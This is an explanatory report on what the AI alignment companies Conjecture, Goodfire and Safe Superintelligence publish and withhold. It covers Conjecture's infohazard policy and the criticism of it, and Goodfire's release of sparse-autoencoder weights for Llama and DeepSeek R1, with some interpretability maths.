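# What venture-backed AI alignment companies publish and what they withhold

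## Which companies are these, and what can they choose to withhold?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well on a huge set of examples. The system can still behave badly in situations the examples didn't cover. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, points out that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant failures remain.

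Universities, nonprofit institutes and the large AI developers do much of the research on AI alignment. A few young companies also do it as their main business, and they fund themselves by selling shares to investors. Three of them have made very different choices about what to publish. Conjecture, in London, adopted a rule of non-disclosure by default, under which nobody shares work until a review has cleared it. Goodfire, in San Francisco, has put some of its models online for anyone to use. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, has published almost nothing.

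### Shares and grants

A foundation that gives a nonprofit institute $1 million to study a safety problem may ask for a report and may insist that the institute publish the results, but it owns no part of the institute and does not expect the money back. A venture capital firm that pays $1 million for a tenth of a new company profits only if someone later pays more for those shares, whether that is another investor, a company that buys the whole business, or the public after a stock market listing. Unlike the foundation, the venture firm therefore has a financial reason to care whether publishing a result makes the company worth more or less.

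Venture-backed companies and nonprofits have different incentives, but these don't fully determine what each publishes. A nonprofit can withhold a result because it seems dangerous or because its staff want to use it in their next grant application, and a company can publish research to attract customers and recruits.

In an August 2024 press release, Goodfire described itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form between the two. Such a corporation can pay its shareholders, but its charter also names a public benefit, which its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interest. The form does not by itself oblige a company to publish research.

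### The three companies

| | Conjecture | Goodfire | Safe Superintelligence (SSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and year | London, 2022 | San Francisco, 2024 | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, 2024 |
| Founders | Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour | Eric Ho, Tom McGrath, Dan Balsam | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy |
| Stated aim | To solve the "AI Alignment Problem" | To advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems | "One goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" |
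| Total raised | $10 million to $25 million; accounts differ | About $207 million | About $8 billion, partly on unconfirmed reports |
| Latest valuation | None made public | $1.25 billion (February 2026) | $32 billion, reported before Nvidia's investment |
| What it publishes | Essays, some research posts and its own rules on secrecy | Research and some interpretability models, alongside a platform for customers | Little beyond a statement of its aim |

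Conjecture grew out of EleutherAI, a volunteer community that built language models and gave them away. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, the community's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest open-source releases of their kind at the time. The people who later adopted non-disclosure by default had therefore started by releasing their models openly. The mission in the table comes from Conjecture's *cognitive emulation* page. Cognitive emulation is the company's attempt to build AI systems with bounded abilities that reason in ways people can follow and control.

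It is uncertain how much money Conjecture raised. An early account of its venture funding gave $10 million, while CyberDB's *Conjecture*, an entry in a directory of technology vendors, gives $25 million with no breakdown. The higher figure may include later rounds, but a directory entry is weak evidence. The investors are better known. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy, Sam Bankman-Fried and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded SSI. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he left to become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Conjecture has therefore already made most of its choices about what to publish.

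Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. It announced a first funding round of $7 million in August 2024. A second round of $50 million followed in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), with the AI developer Anthropic among the investors. The third round was $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to a February 2026 headline on PR Newswire. The total in the table is the sum of the three rounds. Goodfire's main product is Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and alter what happens inside a model.

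Much of this work relies on the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small model trained to split another model's internal activity into separate features that people can often name. The need for it arises because a single unit in a neural network usually responds to several unrelated things, perhaps legal language and the names of rivers, so reading the units one by one tells a researcher little. When a language model processes a word, one of its layers produces a list of numbers, x. The SAE turns x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In a common version the two steps are

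f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and W, V, b and c are the numbers that training adjusts. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is a kind of dictionary. Each entry of f corresponds to a pattern in the model's activity, which a researcher can often name by looking at the texts that switch it on. Adding more of a pattern back into the model can change what it writes. Conjecture's staff published early work with the same method before the company turned to cognitive emulation.

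SSI is by far the largest of the three and the one outsiders know least about. Sutskever was chief scientist at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, until May 2024. SSI is what journalists call a neolab, a new, heavily funded AI research company founded outside the large developers. The $8 billion total comes from *The Economist*, as cited by Singh, and includes $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The Nvidia figure comes from press reports rather than from either company. Seetharaman (2026) relied on an unnamed source in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, and Nvidia spoke only of a "substantial investment", according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*.

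### Infohazards and trade secrets

An alignment company might withhold a result because spreading it would do harm, or because it is worth money while nobody else has it.

The term for the harmful case is infohazard, short for information hazard. The standard definition comes from a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples range from the details of weapons to spoilers for a story. They also include the damage to a firm when a rival obtains its intellectual property, so even the leak of an ordinary business secret is an information hazard by his definition.

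People who work on AI safety usually use "infohazard" more narrowly, though not all in the same way. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) distinguishes information that hurts the person who hears it from information that makes a collective catastrophe more likely if it spreads. Conjecture limited its rule further, to information that would hasten the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to match people across most intellectual work, and expressly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company.

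Safety research can produce hazardous information because it can also help make AI more powerful, an effect called capability spillover. For example, a researcher who works out why a network learns a bad habit may also discover how to make it learn everything faster. Conjecture took it as certain that some of its employees would end up on projects of this sort. It is often unclear whether a new result is hazardous, and a research summary by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" where there is only some chance of harm and no specific reason to expect it.

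Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. British regulations from 2018 set much the same test, which matters for Conjecture as a London company. The owner does not have to register a trade secret, whereas an inventor seeking a patent must describe the invention publicly in return for a temporary monopoly. Trade secret protection is also weaker than a patent's. A rival breaks no trade secret law by reaching the same result independently or by taking apart a product bought on the open market, and the protection ends once the owner publishes the information.

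The same result can be both an infohazard and a trade secret. The first item on Conjecture's list of presumptive infohazards is code that trains networks faster. The company wanted to contain such code because it might hasten AGI. The code would also save a competitor a great deal of money on computing, which gives it commercial value as long as it stays secret. Conjecture asked its employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements, a typical example of the reasonable measures that courts look for in trade secret cases. The agreements would protect the code in the same way for either reason, so an outsider cannot infer the company's reason from the secrecy.

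Trade secrets and hazardous information overlap only partly. A customer list can be a trade secret, but releasing it would not speed up anyone's AI. Conjecture also considered it hazardous to reveal that it was using, or was merely interested in using, a speed-up technique that was already published. The technique could no longer be a trade secret, but the company worried that showing interest in it would draw attention to it.

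### What a company can release, and to whom

"Publishing" covers several separate decisions. Take a company that has trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. It can release or hold back each of the following:

- The existence of the project. An announcement that a team is working on a problem shows rivals where somebody expects results, even if it contains no method.
- The idea, here that a long and mostly empty list of features will pull apart what single units mix together. An idea fits into a conversation, and for that reason it is the hardest item to contain. Conjecture preferred to put whole projects or code repositories under restriction, because it found individual ideas hard to keep track of.
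- Negative results, such as the settings of λ that gave useless features. Journals seldom want these, yet they spare other researchers months of work. They can have commercial value too: the official commentary on the model statute behind most American state trade secret law mentions costly research proving that a process does not work.
- A paper, which explains the method and reports the results that its authors select.
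- The code, with which others can repeat the training and check the paper's claims.
- The training data, meaning the texts on which the company ran the language model to collect its internal activity.
- The weights of the finished SAE. If the company releases these as open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it on their own machines.
- Access through a paid interface. Customers send in text and receive features in return, while the company keeps the weights, sees how people use them and can end the service.

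Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. A demonstration can show that a method works without containing what another team would need to reproduce it at full scale, so a company that has released one may have released very little.

The company also chooses an audience for each item. It can keep the item among the few people who did the work, or share it with all its staff, with chosen partners (often under a contract that forbids them to pass it on), or with everyone. SSI gave Nvidia access to research that it otherwise guards closely, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). The options between full secrecy and full publication matter most when a result is both useful and risky. Nonlinear lists several: continuing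 the work but delaying any release, sharing only part of it, sharing it with people who could judge the danger or prepare a defence, and wording it so that it is harder to misuse.

Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a paid interface in an afternoon or publish a paper next year that it held back this year, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. Publication permanently ends legal protection and puts a hazardous idea beyond control, so both reasons for secrecy favour waiting when a company is unsure. Waiting also has drawbacks, mostly for researchers outside the company.

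A company can publish part of a document and withhold the rest. In July 2022 Conjecture posted its infohazard policy on its website and a public forum and asked readers to criticise it. The post copied the internal document word for word, including the rules on who may know a secret, who decides, and what happens to an employee who leaks on purpose. But under the fourth heading, on information security and storage, Conjecture replaced the details of how it protected its files with a note in brackets, citing security.

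## How did Conjecture decide what to publish?

Conjecture announced its launch in April 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. It said it would publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work, and promised to post there regularly. But it also said that its "publication model is non-disclosure-by-default" and that an internal review would check every piece of work for infohazards before the company shared it.

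A reader asked in the comments how this fitted with EleutherAI, the open-source group that most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from, and whether Conjecture would keep releasing models. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, replied that EleutherAI had never released everything. For instance, it would not have released a model that beat the best existing ones or was larger than any before it. But he said that EleutherAI had trouble with infohazards because it was a public community, which limits how well ideas can be contained.

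Leahy wanted people to publish deliberately, but he did not want to make publishing as hard as possible. Conjecture could not take back a result once it was out, so withholding results by default gave it time to think. It also withheld models by default, though it might release them case by case after asking alignment researchers outside the company.

He also thought this line of work would almost certainly improve capabilities too. He argued that language models may be less useful partly because they do not do what people want, so a technique that fixes this could also make them more powerful. For example, a model that could answer a tax question correctly but imitates a web forum instead would be hard to sell because it is poorly aligned.

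That weekend Adam Shimi, who was about to run Conjecture's incubator for independent researchers, invited readers to question the company in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Leahy used the thread to defend EleutherAI's earlier releases. He argued that the danger of large language models came from the knowledge that they were possible and that scaling laws held (models improve predictably as developers make them larger). He therefore thought that giving researchers the weights would help safety work more than it would hasten AGI. This position is compatible with his case for non-disclosure, which concerned results that nobody outside had seen yet.

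The thread also contains an early example of the rule being applied. Charlie Steiner asked whether today's interpretability tools would still work on more general AI systems. Leahy answered that Conjecture expected they would, but that explaining why might be infohazardous, so he would first put the explanation through internal review. Another reader, riceissa, later asked what the review had concluded but got no reply there. Readers learned that Conjecture was optimistic about a central question in its field, but they could not check whether the optimism was justified.

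Someone else asked how Conjecture would prove to other developers that it was not racing them to AGI. Leahy knew of no reliable method and hoped the company's alignment research would be evidence enough. Non-disclosure weakens that evidence because outsiders can judge only the research they see.

Conjecture's founders controlled what the company published. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, so no investor could outvote them. They told investors that they never wanted to give up control of the company.

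### The policy of July 2022

On 29 July 2022 Conjecture published the written policy that Leahy had promised. The company described everything before it as informal, presumably including the review he had mentioned in April.

Conjecture gave three reasons for making the document public. First, outsiders could hold the company accountable by shaming it if it broke its own rules. Second, it wanted other organisations to adopt similar rules, so that two groups could talk freely, each knowing how the other would treat what it heard. Third, it hoped readers would improve the text, and mentioned that its own reviewers had disagreed about parts of it.

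Conjecture based its case for secrecy inside the company on a calculation. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, the secret survives with probability pⁿ. Conjecture worked out that a secret shared with 30 people has a 74% chance of surviving if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. It concluded that anything it told the whole staff would leak. Five people who are each 95% reliable would have a 77% chance of keeping a secret. Colleagues with the same habits will tend to keep or lose secrets together, so independence is a crude assumption, but adding people still adds risk.

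Conjecture weighed the risks of publishing against the harm of withholding information. It thought that sharing information made people better at alignment research, and that nearly all ideas were valuable only for the thinking they prompted in others. The company therefore tried to restrict a few projects tightly and leave the rest open. Its policy was meant to guard against carelessness, while a separate security effort dealt with spies.

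Every project received one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | Who must agree before it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list, possibly including outsiders | Every member of the project and the infohazard coordinator, to make it private |
| Private | One or more groups, such as all of Conjecture or the staff of another safety organisation | Every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
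| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Conjecture advised its staff to use the "private" label sparingly, because it is hard to define who belongs to a group. Private information could not go into a paper or a forum post. Staff were also to use some discretion with public information, which they could post on the Alignment Forum, for example, without issuing a press release.

Leahy was Conjecture's infohazard coordinator. He knew about every secret and private project, and he and the leader of each new project assigned its label together. They went through what information the project covered, where it was already written down, who knew it and who should know it. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to accept unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to settle at once. Any technical or conceptual project that might "conceivably lead to capabilities progress"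 was to start as secret.

The written policy was narrower than the rule in the launch post, which applied non-disclosure to everything. A project could now be public from its first day if nobody suspected it would make AI more powerful. Leahy had also said in April that outside researchers would advise on whether to publish each piece of work. By July, Conjecture required their approval only for projects that had begun as secret or private. It had not yet decided who they would be, but gave four well-known alignment researchers as examples, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

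Someone who wanted to give a public or private project a more secret label had to persuade the coordinator and, in most cases, the project's leader. Conjecture advised care, since a sudden attempt to hide something tends to draw attention to it.

The policy lists five kinds of information that staff should presume hazardous:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique that does so;
3. a new theory specific enough to lead to such a technique;
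4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training;
5. the fact that it is interested in using one.

Conjecture regarded the first three as obvious and included the last two to avoid advertising such techniques. Taken literally, the last two would affect even harmless papers, because researchers normally report how they trained their models and Conjecture's researchers would have had to leave out any such shortcut. All five concern the speed of training. The list does not cover discoveries that make an already trained model more capable, such as a better way of prompting it, so staff would have had to catch those under the general rule about capabilities.

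Conjecture shared restricted information internally on a need-to-know basis. Staff could tell colleagues that they were working on a secret project, but nothing more about it. Ideally, nobody without a reason to know would learn how many secret projects existed. Conjecture preferred staff to share restricted information by word of mouth because written messages leave copies. It warned them about the editing history in shared documents, boasting to romantic partners, and audiences such as engineers who build more capable models.

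To keep its infohazard policy from leading to deceit, Conjecture adopted what it called meta-honesty. Staff who faced a direct question were to admit that they were following the policy and explain why it existed. But a list of best practices attached to the policy recommends that staff usually avoid implying that infohazards exist and steer the conversation to other work. An employee could follow both by changing the subject until someone asked outright, but an outsider who did not know to ask would not learn about the policy.

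Intentional leaks led to immediate dismissal, even for executives. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional and had to be open about his decision with those who already knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide, perhaps with outside reviewers. Conjecture was more lenient about accidental leaks, especially in the first months, because it wanted staff to report them quickly. Anyone who let a secret slip in conversation was supposed to tell the project's leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who had heard it.

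Conjecture expected secrecy to be hard on its employees. Most were young immigrants who socialized largely with colleagues, and their conversations would naturally turn to work. The company suggested that nobody work only on secret projects, and that a project could include a trusted person for emotional support who would know its outline but not its details. It also thought it should avoid hiring people who found secrets hard to keep.

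### How a result would move through the procedure

Suppose Ana, a Conjecture researcher, is training sparse autoencoders on a small language model in a project labeled public. She finds that rescaling the model's internal activity before each training step cuts the autoencoders' training time by two-thirds. She suspects the same trick would also speed up language model training.

Ana has to treat the trick as hazardous until somebody has checked it, so she tells her project's leader and Leahy instead of mentioning it in the company chat. Closing the whole autoencoder project would be clumsy, so they create a small secret project to test the trick on a language model. An access document names the four people who know: Ana, the leader, Leahy, and the engineer who will run the test. It also contains one approved sentence they may repeat to colleagues but not publish, saying that the team is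 studying numerical stability. Ana moves her existing notes into a restricted folder.

A week later Ana wants help from a colleague who understands optimisation. She proposes him to the project's leader and tells the other members. If a member objects, Leahy decides, and he can also veto a colleague everyone else accepts. Meanwhile, at a conference, a university researcher describes almost the same trick to her. Conjecture worked through a similar case in its guidance for employees. Ana may ask how far he has got, but she may not discuss the trick, even if she will never meet him again.

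Now suppose that the test fails and the trick helps only autoencoders. The trick is harmless and would save other researchers computing time. Leahy and every member of the project must agree to make it private. To publish it, every member must agree again, and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders must approve. Any member can block either step, although Ana's request alone was enough to make the trick secret.

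If the test succeeds, the trick stays secret. Conjecture could still publish the autoencoders without the trick, but anyone repeating the work would need three times as long for training. If the university researcher publishes the same idea six months later, Ana still cannot tell anyone that Conjecture uses it, because the fourth item on the list covers that.

### Objections to the procedure

Several readers who welcomed the policy thought it would be slow. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, disliked the requirement for unanimity and wanted one person to own each decision. In his experience, consulting outside advisers stretches decisions from days to months, so he suggested giving them a deadline of about a month. He also proposed that the coordinator answer the same day on whether to share a private project with a particular person, within two days on adding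 someone to a secret project, and within five working days on changing a project's label. He expected that without these deadlines, researchers would put off sharing and finish their projects later.

Another reader pointed out that the unanimity rule makes a secret harder to open as more people learn it. This is perverse because, by Conjecture's own calculation, a secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. Requiring agreement from, say, two-thirds of a large group would have avoided the problem.

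The Lightcone commenter also worried that because only Leahy would know everything the company was doing, he would have nobody to think through its overall strategy with. The commenter suggested that two people should know all the secrets.

One reader raised a different objection, that the document didn't explain how to decide whether an idea is an infohazard, and why. It described a process, with five examples, and he inferred that the decisions depended on the judgement of the project leaders and the coordinator, unless Conjecture had a fuller policy that it kept secret.

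The criticism is largely right. Beyond the five examples, staff had only a loose test, whether something might conceivably advance capabilities, and some advice on marginal cases. An idea that was useful for alignment and very unlikely to boost capabilities did not need to be secret, but an author with any doubt should consult the coordinator. Conjecture knew about the gap and promised in the policy to write better guidelines after some months of experience. It may have been vague because a detailed list of what makes a result dangerous is also a list of promising ways to make AI more powerful.

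None of these objections led to a visible change in the rules. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version it later kept as a standing page on its website, has the same unanimity rule and the same single coordinator. It omits the earlier promise of better guidelines and adds no new ones. It also omits the names of the proposed outside advisers, although the passage on leaks still refers to the list of trusted sources "above".

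A year after the policy, a former member of Conjecture's staff described how strong secrecy rules can go wrong. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, does not name the company, so his observations may come partly from elsewhere, but they bear closely on its procedure. People had often told him that an idea was extremely dangerous, and when they shared it, he recognised it as something researchers had published years earlier with mixed results. They had not searched the literature, because they did not intend to pursue the idea, and outsiders could not correct them because the idea was secret.

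Beren also saw people gain status from having secrets. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears clever and responsible, and loses nothing if the idea turns out to be worthless. Conjecture had foreseen this problem and wrote that access to a secret was not a sign of rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But it also told the coordinator to accept requests for secrecy by default, so people risked little by making a mistaken claim.

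Beren proposed a much stricter test, under which people should call something an infohazard only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading machine learning conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and is not useful for safety. Conjecture's rule required only a suspicion. Ana's trick would fail Beren's test because she has not tried it at scale and because it also helps interpretability research. The test would miss some real dangers, as another alignment researcher objected, because one component of a future breakthrough may do nothing impressive until somebody has the other parts. Conjecture's procedure did allow for a secret project to test how dangerous an idea was, which answers part of Beren's complaint if the company ran such tests, but it has not published an account of any.

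### What came out, and what did not

Conjecture published a good deal in 2022 despite its rule of non-disclosure. Its best-received post, written by two people under the pseudonym janus, proposed that language models are simulators, systems that imitate many different characters and processes depending on the text they receive. The company also released interpretability work, including a proposal to understand networks through the geometric regions (polytopes) into which they divide their inputs, a study of the structure of weight matrices, and the early report on sparse autoencoders. Much of this was preliminary. One outside researcher understood that the team was unhappy with how long the polytope project had taken, so it had switched to research sprints of about two weeks and wrote up whatever each one produced.

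That record fits the written policy better than the slogan from April. The policy allowed Conjecture to publish interpretability results that described how a network worked without showing how to train one faster. A lot of work was published under this rule, but nobody outside Conjecture can say how much was withheld, because the policy was designed to hide even the number of secret projects.

In February 2023 Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, its plan to build AI systems whose limits people can predict. The announcement described the goal and the reasons for it, but the company withheld details of the plan under its infohazard policy. Readers asked for a concrete research path, the strategic assumptions behind it, and enough detail to judge whether it could succeed, but four months later they had no answers.

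Safety is a plausible reason for this silence. To build a system that reasons step by step as a person does, a company has to make language models do difficult work reliably, and every developer would be interested in the methods for that. But Conjecture might also have said nothing because the methods were commercially valuable or because it had not yet worked them out, and a reader in 2023 could not tell which explanation was right. Under its policy, Conjecture could have labeled the details private and shown them to a few trusted researchers elsewhere, who could then have reported whether the plan made sense. Any such review would have helped outsiders only if they had heard of it.

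In June 2023, anonymous critics posted a long assessment of Conjecture on the EA Forum and LessWrong. They suggested that the company publish more technical detail unless it had a concrete hazard in mind, and in that case let a small group of outside researchers evaluate the work.

The critics' main complaint about the earlier research was that Conjecture published too readily, with a bar so low that it diluted the field's standards. They thought the posts did not make clear how confident the writers were, seemed to use evidence selectively, and together amounted to less than one workshop paper. The company had published no peer-reviewed articles, though by then it had grown from 4 people to at least 22. The complaint is consistent with Conjecture's policy, since its review asked whether work was dangerous, and passing it did not mean that the work was good.

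The critics also described a wave of departures. The two people behind janus left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the turn to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the sparse autoencoder report. The critics linked these departures to the change of direction, not to secrecy. But the people who left had written most of Conjecture's public research, so its published output would probably have shrunk under any publication policy.

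The critics called the policy a fairly standard way of separating projects, like the arrangements in hedge funds or classified research, but more restrictive than they would have advised. Like the Lightcone commenter, they worried about how much only Leahy knew, but their reason was that employees who cannot see most of the company's work cannot tell whether it is making AI more dangerous, and so cannot object. They said they did not know how much secrecy there really was.

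The critics also doubted that the rule would last, since Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. Leahy had changed his mind about releasing models before. In 2019, as a student, he published the training code for his copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, planned to release the full model, let others persuade him not to, and then released it that November, a week after OpenAI published its own. In June 2021 he argued that releasing large models would help alignment, but less than a year later he was running a company that withheld them by default. This history supports the critics' narrower claim that outsiders could not count on the rule staying in place, though some of it looks like ordinary learning from events, and waiting for OpenAI to go first was arguably the cautious choice.

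Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a "hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They said it relied on private conversations and outdated plans. The critics replied that over 90% of it came from public information and their own impressions, though they removed two details. Conjecture agreed with the critics that its research output had been weak, and noted that it had already written this itself. It also complained that the critics had ignored its current direction, and they answered that there was little public information about it.

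An outside researcher who defended Conjecture thought it healthy for a safety organisation to publish rough findings early, when others can still criticise and redirect them. He said two of the interpretability posts had changed what some independent researchers worked on. He also warned against judging the company by its public output, since a lot of its research was not public. That is fair, but it also means outsiders have no basis for judging the company favourably.

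One of the policy's three aims was for other organisations to adopt similar rules, which would make it easier to share secrets safely. Conjecture reported that many had been supportive in conversation, but that none had publicly committed to such a policy by then.

### The policy after the company

In September 2025 Conjecture's website still had a page setting out the policy, followed by an invitation to apply for jobs. The original post was also still on the site in August 2026, five months after Leahy announced that the company was winding down. These pages do not show whether anyone was applying the policy.

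Conjecture's published policy sets no date after which a secret expires and does not explain what happens to restricted projects if the company stops work. Every member of a restricted project had to agree to open it, along with either the coordinator or the outside advisers. The coordinator now works for ControlAI, many of the researchers left years ago, and the published list of advisers only ever contained suggested names. Unless the founders decide otherwise, whatever Conjecture still kept secret in 2026 will probably stay unpublished, including any results that turned out to be harmless.

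## What does Goodfire release, and what does it keep?

Goodfire has no public counterpart to Conjecture's infohazard policy. The safety policy it posted on its website in December 2024 covers harmful content and misuse of the company's tools, but has no rule about which research to publish. Outsiders have to infer Goodfire's practice from what it has released and what it has kept in-house.

### The sparse autoencoders for Llama

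Goodfire's first release, in September 2024, was a chat page where visitors could talk to Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, and turn some of its features up or down. Goodfire kept the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that supplied the features on its own servers, but the accompanying post, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes most of how it was trained. Goodfire collected the model's internal activity at layer 19 and trained the SAE to minimise the sum described earlier. It tuned λ, the weight on sparsity, and took its other settings from notes that Anthropic had published in April 2024. For the method itself, the first work Goodfire cited was the rough interim report that Lee Sharkey's team had posted in 2022 while at Conjecture.

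Goodfire also reported what had not worked. Training on general web text instead of conversations produced interesting features, but they carried over poorly to a chat model. Mixing the two kinds of text produced a wider range of features, but more of them rarely or never switched on, and the rest seemed less suitable for steering. A competitor would have had to pay for several training runs to learn this.

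On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for download on Hugging Face. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the smaller one is for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and the larger one is for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

The announcement includes a sparsity figure for each SAE. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If f(xᵢ) is the list of features that the SAE produces for the i-th of N tokens, then

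L0 = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ)‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ counts the entries of f that are not zero. L0 is 91 for the smaller SAE and 121 for the larger, so a researcher who examines a single token finds about a hundred active features to interpret. A lower L0 makes that job shorter but usually worsens the reconstruction. Goodfire measures the damage with a second number, fidelity:

fidelity(x) = (l_SAE(x) − l(x)) / (l_ablated(x) − l(x)).

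Here l(x) is the language model's ordinary prediction error, l_SAE(x) is its error when the rebuilt list x̂ replaces x, and l_ablated(x) is its error when zeros replace x. In this form, 0 means the SAE loses nothing and 1 means it does no better than zeros. Goodfire did not include fidelity scores in the January announcement, so anyone who wants to know how much of Llama's computation the SAEs miss has to measure it.

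Someone with the files can see which features are active at each token and can also steer the model. The SAE never rebuilds x perfectly, so x = Vf + c + ε, where ε is whatever it missed. To steer, a researcher changes an entry of f to get a new list f̃, then passes Vf̃ + c + ε to the next layer. In December 2024, Goodfire illustrated this by asking Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 the answer included a little pirate speech, and at about 0.5 its style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, yet the language model that Goodfire used as a judge still gave the answer a high score, a weakness Goodfire itself pointed out. Goodfire tested steering with the January SAEs in much the same way, with a language model scoring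 the answers from 0 to 10.

The download leaves out the program that trained the SAEs and the names of the features, both of which a researcher would want. The announcement does not offer the program, though a competent team could write one from the 2024 recipe. The 70B file holds only numbered features, and on the page that accompanies it, Goodfire directed people who wanted names to Ember, its hosted platform. A user can recreate the names by the procedure Goodfire described in 2024: collect texts that activate a feature at various strengths, ask a language model what they have in common, and check whether the answer helps a model tell those texts from others. This takes many calls to a language model, because each feature needs its own.

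"Open weights" describes Goodfire's SAE release better than "open source", the company's own term. Anyone who downloads the larger SAE has to accept Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, which restricts use in ways that a standard open-source licence does not.

### The sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1

In April 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They were the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, or for any model of that size, according to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Goodfire trained one on reasoning texts that it had assembled and released with the SAE, and the other on OpenR1-Math, an existing public dataset for mathematical reasoning.

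Few independent researchers can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Someone with an ordinary computer can use them to look up feature 15072, which Goodfire named "Answer Quickly", and judge whether the name fits. This makes the R1 release more complete than the Llama release, because users can work out what the features mean without Goodfire's platform.

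The post includes two practical findings about steering R1. Steering works only if it starts after the model has written an opening phrase about what the user asked. Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this phrase as part of the question, since over 95% of its English reasoning starts with "Okay,". The second finding is that if a researcher steers some features too strongly, R1 goes back to its original behaviour before its output turns to nonsense. Someone who downloaded the files without knowing the first finding could easily have concluded that the SAEs did not work.

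Goodfire kept the tools it used to train the SAEs. These were its own software for running very large models and its own training infrastructure, and it listed neither among its releases. The software is probably worth more to a competitor than the SAEs, since it can produce new SAEs for other models.

### What Goodfire filtered out

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the Llama 3.1 8B SAE and about 3.5% from the 70B one, according to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (December 2024). These totals include dead features, which never activate. The share removed as harmful is therefore smaller, but Goodfire did not say by how much. The gap between 30% and 3.5% may come entirely from dead features, so it is not evidence that the smaller model contained more dangerous material.

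Most of the harmful features were related to graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire traced them to the chat dataset, which includes unpleasant real conversations. The company's safety policy also mentions explicit material and malicious behaviour.

The percentages come from a post about the hosted service, which opened 18 days before the files went online. Goodfire also removed toxic features from the 70B file before releasing it, according to its download page. It probably treated the 8B file the same way, since both SAEs also powered the hosted service.

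If Goodfire deletes a feature from the SAE, whatever that feature captured ends up in the steering equation's error term, ε, which steering leaves alone. Llama can still describe a violent crime, but the user no longer has a ready-made control for that subject. Someone with bad intentions could get the control back by training a new SAE, which would take computing power and some skill, because the model, the conversations and most of the training recipe are public.

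The filter is a bigger problem for safety researchers, because it removes the features for malicious behaviour that they would need to build a detector for malicious requests. Goodfire offers these features to safety researchers who write to the company. It says it evaluates each request carefully, but it has not published its criteria.

Goodfire's filter targets offensive or criminal content, which has little to do with infohazards as Conjecture defined them. In December 2024, Goodfire argued that publishing SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect larger risks, such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models themselves did not seem capable enough. This argument is reasonable for Llama 3.3, but it weakens as open models improve. Goodfire recognised this and promised to develop safety tests as it worked on larger models. The tests were to "form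 the foundation of a Responsible Scaling Plan", a document in which an AI developer commits to precautions at set levels of capability.

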